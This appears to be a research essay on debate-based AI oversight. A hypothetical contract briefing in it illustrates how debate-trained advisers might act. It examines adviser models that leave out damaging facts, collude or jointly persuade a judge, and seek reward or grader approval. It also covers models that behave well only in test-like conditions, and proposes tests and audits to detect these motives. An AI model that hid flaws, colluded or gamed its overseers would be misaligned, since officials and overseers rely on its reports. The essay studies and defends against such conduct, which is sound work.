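| Reward | Has no motive either way, unless she suspects that someone is scoring her | Only if he suspects that someone is scoring him |
| Pleasing the official | Keeps quiet if the official seems keen to sign | Only if the official seems to want objections |
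| Being right | Reports it | Yes, to check his advice |
| Being helpful | Probably reports it | Yes, because the official asked for the case against |
| An unrelated long-term aim | Whatever serves that aim | Only if that serves his aim |
| No single goal, only habits | Leaves it out if she has learned to skip weak points | Only in the places where he usually found flaws |

A wish to win makes Bob more useful to the official and Alice less useful. If both advisers want to win, the official may depend entirely on Bob to find the clause Alice left out. If both want to be right, Alice reports the clause herself. The official is worst off if Alice still leaves out awkward facts and Bob no longer looks for them. One model could behave in both these ways, because training reinforces Alice's omissions and Bob's searches on separate turns, and one habit may outlast the other.

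A helpful Alice is harder to predict than the table suggests. She might decide that the official needs to know about the clause, or she might take "argue for signing" as an instruction to leave the objections to Bob, as a barrister would.

Buhl and colleagues would keep training the advisers while people use them. But they rely on this only where the stakes are low, so it doesn't cover the official, who is making one large decision.

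### When Bob would expose the omission

Even an Alice who wants the contract signed may mention the clause if she thinks Bob will find it. Suppose the official has an 80% chance of signing without knowing about it, a 50% chance if Alice mentions it and explains why it is tolerable, and a 20% chance if Bob exposes it after she has kept quiet. If f is the chance that Bob finds the clause and reports it, keeping quiet gives Alice a chance of

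0.8(1 − f) + 0.2f = 0.8 − 0.6f

Mentioning the clause gives her 0.5, so she does better by mentioning it whenever f is above 0.5. The official then hears about the clause because Bob might have found it, even when he wouldn't have.

This only works if Alice believes Bob is looking. She is a copy of him, so she may know roughly how hard he tries when nobody is scoring him. And if she can read his brief before writing her own, she'll see that he has missed the clause and not mention it. The official would do better to collect the two briefs separately and then give Bob time for another look.

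The economists' theorems on full revelation mostly don't cover this case. They assume that each adviser could reveal everything alone, and Bob can't reveal a clause he hasn't noticed.

If Bob wants reward, the official may be able to give him a reason to look. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that one copy of a reward-seeking model would readily expose another to gain reward, since each copy cares only about the reward for what it is doing now. Developers might not have to retrain the model to redirect it. If they have always described rewards truthfully, telling it about a new reward in the prompt could be enough. So someone could tell Bob that a trainer will score his brief, and then score it. Redwood Research doubts that false promises would keep working, because advanced models will probably learn from their experience in deployment.

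But a model that wants reward has a reason to do well only in ways that someone might check. The higher fees would start two years later, long after anyone had scored the brief, so Bob might write a thorough-looking list of minor objections without ever opening the annex.

Bob's motive could also change while he is in use. Redwood Research suggests that when seeking reward no longer makes sense, an AI may start to reflect on what it is doing, with unpredictable results. A copy that adopts a new aim could pass it on to others through shared memory. Two advisers who keep shared notes on hundreds of contracts would be more exposed to this than two who start afresh each time. Redwood Research calls its analysis speculative, but acting on the point about shared notes takes little effort.

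### Stand-ins for winning

Alice and Bob may also have learned goals that were opposed in every training debate but aren't opposed in general. Vojtech Kovarik's 2020 post *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* assumes, for the sake of argument, that debaters care only about the reward for their answers. A commenter on the post asked what a trained debater would be trying to bring about.

Suppose the judge rules for the first debater by pressing a button with a finger, which sends current through a wire. The press and the current always occur together in training, so rewarding wins can't favour one over the other as a stand-in for winning. The first debater might come to want a finger on the button, while the second might come to want no current in the wire.

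Let P be 1 if a finger presses the button and 0 if not, and let C be 1 if current flows and 0 if not. The first debater's payoff is P and the second's is 1 − C, so together they get

P + (1 − C) = 1 + P − C

In training, P always equals C, so the debaters' total reward is always one and they are perfect opponents. If the human unplugs the button and then presses it, P is 1 and C is 0, and both debaters get what they want. They would therefore work together to persuade the human to do this.

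In another version, each debater wants voltage in its own wire, and the human has a switch that sends a one-volt pulse to one wire or the other. Both debaters gain if they persuade the human to connect the wires to a high-voltage supply instead.

The commenter thought that debate could work with either the finger or the current as a stand-in, as long as both debaters had learned the same one. If one debater wants current to flow and the other wants it not to, unplugging the button helps only the second, so the first will object. Self-play makes a shared stand-in more likely because both debaters have the same weights. They could still learn different ones, because the model learns what winning looks like for Alice from one half of the batch and for Bob from the other half.

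In the contract case, suppose Alice learned to want the judge to accept her proposal, and Bob learned to want the judge to agree that his objections are sound. In training, a judge who found Bob's objections sound usually rejected the answer, so the two wishes conflicted. But the official deciding on the contract can satisfy both by telling Bob that he has raised excellent points and then signing. If Alice praises Bob's objections and promises that the supplier will address them, both get what they want. Neither has to propose a deal to the other, and Bob has no reason to look for a clause that would make the official reject the contract.

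Advisers can find common ground even when they want exactly opposite things, if they also disagree about the facts. The commenter imagined two debaters with different beliefs about a physical constant. They could cooperate to build another AI that would measure the constant and use the result to decide whether to press the button, because each would expect to win. Kovarik accepted the point and gave a simpler example: if I think something is chocolate, and you hate me and think it is poison, we'll both be happy for me to eat it. He had assumed that the debaters were copies of each other, which would rule out most such cases.

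Alice and Bob are copies, but Alice has read the clause and Bob hasn't. Suppose she proposes that the official judge the supplier only by its cost over the first two years. Bob thinks the supplier is expensive from the start, so he agrees, and the clause drops out of the discussion. If Bob were more careful, he would wonder why Alice was so keen on that test.

Kovarik replied more broadly that developers have to stop any capable AI from grabbing the button, whether or not it has an opponent, and he thought it was a mistake to rely on the other debater for this. That seems right for tampering with wires and power supplies. He treated preventing debaters from jointly talking the human into rewarding both of them as a separate problem, and there he was content to rely on the opponent. The contract case belongs with this second problem, since Alice and Bob only use words and the official only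 makes an ordinary decision. If their goals are no longer opposed, as in the case described, the opponent is no longer much protection.

The commenter did see some hope for debate, because in a perfectly zero-sum game at least one debater will dislike any given strange outcome and try to prevent it. Preventing such an outcome may be easier than bringing it about.

### Whether fears of collusion are too human

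*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that cooperation offers no benefit in a two-player zero-sum game but can help both players when the total payoff isn't fixed. If Alice and Bob now care about different things, they could both benefit from keeping quiet together, though they wouldn't necessarily do so.

The best-known objection to non-zero-sum debate is that it might encourage debaters to collude. Abram Demski proposed a game of this kind in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. A debater earns 1 point for an argument that seems to defeat the other side's last one, and the other side loses 2. Debaters can also concede without penalty, which Demski wanted them to do when they had nothing true to add. He acknowledged that if a debater can always find *some* convincing objection, true or false, the game resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each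 player does better by attacking, but both do better if neither attacks than if both do.

In a simplified single round, where both sides choose at the same time, the payoffs are:

| | Bob attacks | Bob holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice attacks** | −1 each | Alice +1, Bob −2 |
| **Alice holds back** | Alice −2, Bob +1 | 0 each |

Whatever Bob does, Alice gets one more point by attacking. Two people in this position might see that they would both do better by holding back, and come to trust each other to do it.

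A reply in the discussion of Demski's post argues that worries about collusion credit the training process with too much of this human reasoning. If the trainer rewards each move only for its immediate results, the update compares attacking with holding back in the same situation. Attacking scores higher, so it becomes more common. Training never compares a world where both sides attack with one where both hold back. The reply accepts that some training methods lack this property and says developers would have to avoid them. It also accepts that training might produce a model with an internal planner that colludes for its own reasons, which would need other remedies.

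This is a good answer to fears about what the *updates* will do, and it fits the experiment in which Brown and colleagues suspected collusion but ruled it out. But it doesn't help much with the contract, where no more updates will push Bob towards attacking. He'll probably continue for a while if he has a strong habit of attacking, but if he is a planner with a goal, he'll attack when it serves the goal.

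Some fears of collusion seem to draw heavily on human psychology. One reader of Buhl and colleagues' safety case compared debaters to two prisoners who argue before a third prisoner, for the benefit of a dictator. The reader thought the prisoners might value escape more than any prize in the game, and that two or even all three of them might cooperate to get it. But prisoners want freedom before the game starts, and a language model may or may not enter training with a similar wish. A member of the safety-case team answered that a debater who deliberately hides a flaw gives up the reward for pointing it out. If developers could verify that further exploration wouldn't earn the debaters much more reward, that would be some evidence against collusion. This test only works when there is a reward to give up, so it can't be run on the contract briefing.

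Another commenter on debate thought careful design and large groups of AIs could make collusion very unlikely, but expected that two unconstrained debaters would almost certainly come to collude as their abilities grew far beyond ours. The more ordinary, practical danger for the official is that Alice doesn't mention the clause and Bob doesn't look for it, which has the same result as if they had agreed to hide it.

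Demski later conceded, after an exchange with Rohin Shah, that the post gave little argument for preferring non-zero-sum scoring. But another of its points still applies to Alice. In ordinary debate, one side usually has to defend something false. Even if developers had a tool that could detect dishonest reasoning, they couldn't simply penalise that reasoning, because they would be penalising one debater for arguing its assigned side. Demski's game avoids this problem because neither side has to lie. A developer who wants Alice to volunteer the clause after training may have to teach her to do so outside zero-sum debates.

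### What carries over from reinforcement learning

Training on a narrow task sometimes changes a model's behaviour far outside that task. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied how reward hacking can lead to wider misalignment. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) cites their study, among others, as evidence that models which learn one narrow kind of misbehaviour can later give harmful advice, deceive people or sabotage safety research. The spread can be uneven, as in Mallen's example of a model that cared about reward hacking in coding but not in chat.

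Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether good behaviour spreads too. They trained two models on the same data for 95% of the computing budget. For the other 5%, one model continued with standard training, while the other was trained on health conversations, with rewards for traits such as truthfulness and caution. The second model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On a test with impossible coding tasks, where a higher score means less cheating, it scored 0.40 and the standard model scored 0.14.

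The content of the reward seems to have mattered more than the conversations. In a separate control, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a model on conversations covering many subjects, but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the beneficial traits. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten evaluations, while a model rewarded for the traits on the same conversations improved significantly on seven.

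This makes it more plausible that a reward for winning debates, even as a small part of training, could affect how Alice and Bob behave when briefing an official, but it is less clear how. The OpenAI experiment rewarded truthfulness in every conversation where it came up, whereas debate training rewards the model for finding flaws in one role and for keeping quiet about them in the other. If the model generalizes from this, it could learn to examine documents closely, which the official would welcome, or it could learn unwelcome habits, such as saying whatever helps its assigned side or just being less candid.

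The model might instead learn no general lesson, if it treats debate as a part to play. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that training determines a model's motivations even less than its actions, so developers might be able to keep a model's values sound even when training rewards greedy behaviour. A developer could try this with debate by encouraging the model to see its attacks as a service to the judge. Alice might then mention the clause when briefing an official, because the official has no judge to protect them.

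Developers usually train a model further after any one stage, so a motive learned in debate would have to survive later training. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice, then tested them on a set of general alignment questions. A model trained on beneficial traits lost 0.07 points, compared with 0.46 for a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. They note that the comparison can't show whether the beneficial traits made the difference, because a large amount of reinforcement learning of any kind might make existing behaviour harder to change. If so, debate training could also leave lasting habits.

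*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, tested more directly whether learned exploits spread. It put language models in four training environments with deliberate loopholes. The models learned to appear safe only in situations that resembled tests, to exaggerate their confidence in their answers, to copy text that raised an automatic score, and to tamper with a score they could edit. These strategies carried over to other tasks in "structured but limited ways". In several cases, they lasted longer when learned from reward than when learned by imitating another model.

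For the official, the most worrying of the four habits is behaving well only in test-like situations. A version of Bob with this habit would have a debate record that looked excellent, because he would search every document in a scored debate, but he would only skim them in a briefing.

### What competitive games teach

Zero-sum games can teach skills that are useful elsewhere. In *SPIRAL*, a small Qwen model played tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game against itself. Its average score on eight reasoning tests rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, although it had never trained on problems like those. The researchers found examples of reasoning habits carrying over from the games to mathematics, such as working through cases one by one and calculating expected values.

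Competition may explain less of the improvement than this suggests. In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 26 more zero-sum games. They first trained the same small model to imitate a larger one playing these games against itself. This raised the small model's average on 13 reasoning tests from 45.5% to 62.5%, and its own self-play then added only 2.4 points. Imitating a similar amount of the larger model's non-game reasoning instead gave an average of 60.8%. So most of the gain seems to have come from imitating a better reasoner.

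A skill closer to what Bob needs also transfers to new settings. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes models that learned to find loopholes in regulations. Each loophole was closed after a model exploited it. Models trained only on historical regulations found more loopholes in two sets of artificial rules than models trained directly on those sets. The best of them led by more than 15 percentage points on both. A critic with this ability would have a good chance of finding the fee clause if it opened the annex.

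These experiments measured what the models could do, so they don't show what Bob would choose to do in the contract case. The debate experiments don't show this either, because neither Kenton and colleagues nor Arnesen and colleagues tested whether a trained advocate still takes a side on a task with no verdict.

Other research on games gives some reason to expect that how the task is framed will matter. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models had become more alike in competitive play than in their willingness to cooperate. Two critics with equally good debate records might therefore behave quite differently if a briefing gave them something to gain from cooperating.

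Small changes in wording can also matter. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), the larger models almost always cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma when the options were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", whatever the payoffs. When the researchers renamed the options "Circle" and "Square", the models made a noisy mixture of choices instead. They had apparently been responding more to the words than to the incentives.

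If Bob's opposition depends on wording in the same way, the official's phrasing could determine whether he reads the annex. "Argue against Alice's proposal before a judge" resembles his training. But if the official writes "Let me know if you have any concerns about this contract," which sounds like an ordinary request to an assistant, Bob may respond as the agreeable assistant he was before he learned to debate.

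## How to find out what a trained advocate wants

A critic's debate record is little help in predicting that it will skim an annex when an official words a request differently. Win rates measure how well the critic argues, and several different goals would lead it to argue equally well. In self-play, win rates may not even show whether the critic is improving. If Alice and Bob improve at the same pace, Bob might win 40% of debates at both the start and the end of training. Kenton and colleagues got round this problem by running matches between older and newer versions, but those matches only show when each player was learning, not what it was trying to achieve.

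A debater's private reasoning seems more promising, but it can be ambiguous. Suppose Bob thinks, before he writes, that the judge will reject the solution if he points to step four. He may want the rejection itself or the reward that follows. He may have found a real error and want the judge to understand it. Or he may just be following his prompt, since debate prompts often mention judges and winning. In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues told debaters that winning was "the primary objective" and forbade them to concede, so a debater that reasoned about how to win may only have been repeating its instructions.

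More reasoning doesn't necessarily make the motive clearer. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied part of the training run behind o3, before any safety training. The model reasoned more and more about how someone might be grading or monitoring it, which they call metagaming. It increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" to mean some unseen overseer. They say that readers can't tell directly from the model's reasoning why it took misaligned actions. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes layers of guesses about what the testers want the model to think they want, which "permits nearly any interpretation".

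A model that never mentions grading may still take it into account. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

### Tests that pull the goals apart

A better approach is to change something that matters to one goal but not to the others, and see whether the critic's behaviour changes. Suppose a trained critic has to argue against an answer and knows of a real flaw in it. Six changes to the debate should lead critics with different goals to behave differently. These tests are proposals, and nobody seems to have run them on a debate-trained model, so the entries are predictions:

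| Test | Wants its side to win | Wants reward | Wants to please the judge | Wants to be right | Has only habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the reward | Reports the flaw | Has no motive to report it | Reports it if the judge seems to want objections | Reports the flaw | Reports it if it resembles flaws from training |
| Pay the critic to lose | Argues to win anyway | Throws the debate | Follows the judge's mood | Reports the flaw | Argues as usual |
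| Make the winning critique one that the judge will dislike | Writes the winning critique | Writes whichever earns more | Writes the pleasant one | Writes the accurate one | Writes in its usual style |
| Bring in a judge with different tastes | Changes tactics to get the same verdict | Changes tactics if this judge sets the reward | Changes tactics, and perhaps the verdict it argues for | Makes the same points, perhaps in other words | Keeps its old tactics |
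| Offer both advocates a reward for silence | Refuses | Accepts if silence pays more than winning | Refuses, unless the judge would rather not know | Refuses | Ignores the offer |
| Switch the critic's side midway | Plays the flaw down | Plays it down if the new side sets the reward | Follows the judge's mood | Keeps saying that the flaw matters | Slips back into attacking |

No single test is enough to show what a trained advocate wants. A critic that wants its side to win and one that only acts out of habit would both refuse payment to lose, but testing them with a new judge should distinguish them. A helpful character playing a part would be harder to identify. It would argue for its side because the prompt asks it to, and it might treat the offer of payment as a new instruction.

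Offering a critic a reward for losing is a mild version of what Redwood Research calls an honest test. In the full version, developers truthfully offer a model control of its own training in an isolated container and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about its current reward should accept, even if it knows the developers won't deploy it afterwards, while one that cares about reaching deployment should decline. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and the model has reason to suspect the developers will interrupt it and train the behaviour away. If they do, the model may learn not to believe such offers.

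In their 2025 study of moral dilemmas, Carro and colleagues came close to testing whether models would rather win or please the judge. They described a judge likely to disagree with the models' own views, then asked the models, which hadn't trained on debate, which side they wanted to defend. The models often switched to the judge's side, but they rarely abandoned their earlier views when the researchers left out the description. The judge's supposed opinions therefore caused most of the switching. But the models could have switched either to please the judge or because agreeing with her was the easiest way to win. To separate these motives, researchers would need a judge who likes one side but is likely to vote for the other, such as someone who hopes a contract is sound but has promised to follow the evidence, which suggests it isn't.

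### When the model recognises the test

The easiest way to run any of these tests is to put the new rules in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues tried this with coding tasks, telling models that the grader preferred one style of code and users or OpenAI's leadership preferred another. The models tended to follow the grader, but the results were unstable. When the conflict between grader and users appeared in the user's message, GPT-5.5 favoured the grader by 40 percentage points. With one added line hinting at a hidden test, it favoured the users by 5 points. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 wrote that the stated preference might be a "trap to see if model chooses grading over OpenAI".

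Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that o3's explicit recognition of alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during the part of training they studied, although that training included no alignment tasks. Later alignment training didn't reliably remove metagaming, which is reasoning about being tested or graded. Metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% on an impossible coding task. In a test about falsifying records, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about being graded.

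Debate training could make this problem worse, because a judge evaluates the model throughout training. If a prompt says that nobody is scoring the exchange, a reward-seeking critic may suspect that someone is, guess that the testers want candour, and report the flaw. It would then look just like a critic that wants to be right. Hiding the flaw would be harder to explain as an attempt to please the testers, although models sometimes guess wrongly about what a test rewards.

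Højmark and colleagues' main method, the invented documents that changed o3's beliefs about its grader, avoids stating the conflict in the prompt. In one set of documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts, the grader rewards one kind of code and users want the opposite. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on these and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had nothing to imitate. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary tasks and measured

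gap = logit R₁ − logit R₂, where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R))

R₁ is how often one copy takes an action when it believes the grader rewards that action, and R₂ is how often the other copy takes it when it believes the grader rewards the opposite. The logarithm makes changes near 0% or 100% comparable with changes in the middle. For the o3 checkpoint that broke its promise 87% of the time under one belief and 9% under the other, the gap is about 4.2. For an earlier checkpoint, with rates of 40% and 24%, the gap is about 0.7.

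The documents have to describe two conflicting preferences because a model may otherwise generalise from one to the other. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain style of code and concluded that the leadership must favour that style too. Likewise, a critic that learns only that graders reward losing might infer that its developers want it to lose.

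Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained to please, respectively, the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right target in nearly every comparison, though the user-pleasing model still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding problems until the models learned to cheat by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, this training raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. Anyone testing advocates would need a similar check, perhaps on a model deliberately trained to care which side wins.

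The method has weaknesses. A small gap might mean that a model doesn't seek reward, or only that the documents were poor. Models sometimes failed to use their new beliefs in complicated tasks, and more capable models may notice that someone has altered their beliefs.

### A test of whether the side still matters

The contract briefing suggests a test of whether a model still wants its side to win after the debate. This, too, is a proposal:

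1. The researchers assign the model at random to argue for or against signing a contract, and it debates a copy of itself.
2. After the last speech, the official says that the debate is over and that she will decide alone, without naming a winner.
3. She then sends an annex that neither side has seen, and asks what she should know about it. One clause makes the contract a bad deal.
4. The researchers record whether the model's reply mentions the clause.

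By the third step, the instruction to argue for a side no longer applies. A helpful character should report the clause whichever side it argued for, but a model that argued for signing and still wants its side to win has a reason to leave the clause out.

The researchers would make the official sound keen to sign in half of the trials and reluctant in the other half. They would also fine-tune one copy of the model on documents in which graders reward reporting problems after a debate and developers discourage it, and a second copy on documents in which developers reward it and graders discourage it. Combined with the two assigned sides, these variations give eight conditions.

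The main control is the same model before debate training, given the same fine-tuning and tested in the same eight conditions. A second control, trained on the same problems with an answer key instead of debates, would show whether reinforcement learning without debate has the same effect. The researchers would use only annexes in which copies with no assigned side reliably spot the clause, to rule out inability. They would also include some harmless annexes, to detect whether a model invents problems.

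The measure is how much each change affects the share of replies that mention the clause:

| Result after debate training, compared with before | Goal it favours |
|---|---|
| The assigned side matters much more | Its side winning |
| The official's mood matters much more | Pleasing the judge |
| Beliefs about the grader matter much more | Reward |
| Nothing matters much, and the model nearly always reports the clause | Being right or being helpful |
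| The assigned side matters, but only when the request resembles a debate prompt | None, only habits |

Suppose that before debate training, the model reports the clause 94% of the time after arguing against signing and 90% of the time after arguing for it. After training, the figures are 96% and 60%. The effect of the assigned side has grown by 32 points, from 4 to 36. If each figure is based on 300 independent replies, the standard error of that increase is about 4 points, so the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the model trained with an answer key showed no such increase, debate would be the likely cause.

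If a model only wants a favourable verdict, its side would not affect its response here, because the official won't name a winner. The researchers could repeat the test with an official who promises to name one. They would also have to vary the wording of the final request, since a model might keep defending its side only because it had just written several speeches for it. The untrained model would have this tendency too, but debate training might strengthen it.

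### What auditors can already find

The proposed test starts from a list of possible goals, which auditors often don't have. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue whatever is rated highly by reward models, the programs that score a model's outputs during training. This goal is similar to pleasing a judge. The researchers gave the model 52 false beliefs about what reward models rate highly, including that recipes score better with chocolate in them, even when it is inappropriate. They then trained the model to hide its goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it, and three of them succeeded.

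*Diff Mining* (2026) recovered part of the same secret by comparing the model's scores for possible next words before and after fine-tuning. The words that stood out included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language from another of the false beliefs) and "AI", which pointed to the common theme. Odd tastes are easy to notice, but if a critic had learned that judges like confident wording, the comparison might turn up "clearly" and "fatal", which would fit almost any goal an advocate could have.

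Other hidden behaviours have been harder to find. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58%. It used a second AI to write many varied openings, which the model then continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that examined the model's internal activity generally helped less.

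The investigator's success depended heavily on how the models were trained. Across all the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing. With models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, which penalised confessions, it succeeded 22.2% of the time. An advocate learns from its own rewarded speeches, which are more like example conversations than documents. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that deliberately implanted behaviours may be easier to detect than ones that emerge more diffusely, as a wish to win presumably would.

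One of their models gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this through conversation, but nearly always discovered it when it could make the model write the *user's* messages, because those messages mentioned working at Anthropic. The same method might make a trained advocate write messages from judges, but that would reveal only that it had trained on debates.

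Still, debate researchers have an advantage over these investigators because they already know the main hypotheses about advocates. Sheshadri and colleagues found that checking a hypothesis about a model is easier than thinking of the right one, and that investigators sometimes misread good evidence they already had. For debate researchers, most of the work is designing situations where the hypotheses make different predictions.

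### Predicting disclosure without naming a goal

Even a well-designed test may give different answers in different situations. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, since a model might think about graders when it writes code and about users when it chats. Similarly, a critic could want its side to win in mathematics debates but want to please the official in a contract briefing, so a test in one setting would be weak evidence about the other.

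The critic may also have no single goal. In the contract test, the assigned side might change the disclosure rate by 20 percentage points, and the official's mood might change it by 15. Calling this critic a winner-seeker or a judge-pleaser would ignore half of the result. The two percentages already describe the critic's motivation in this setting, as *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses the word.

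Someone overseeing an AI system could therefore ask how often the critic will report a serious flaw under the conditions of use, rather than what it wants. Developers can measure this by planting flaws in realistic work and giving the critic the same prompts, documents and time limits it will have later. If the critic reports all n planted flaws, they can be 95% confident that it would miss fewer than about 3/n of similar flaws. That limit is 5% for 60 flaws and 1% for 300. A hospital that makes hundreds of similar purchases a year may find this figure more useful than a theory of the critic's motives.

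But the estimate applies only if the planted flaws resemble the real ones and the critic can't tell them apart. A critic that wants reward may report every planted flaw because it suspects a check, and still fail to report the fee clause. Developers also can't plant kinds of flaws they haven't thought of. For those they have to extrapolate, so it matters whether the critic reported the planted flaws because it wanted its side to win or because it expected a check.
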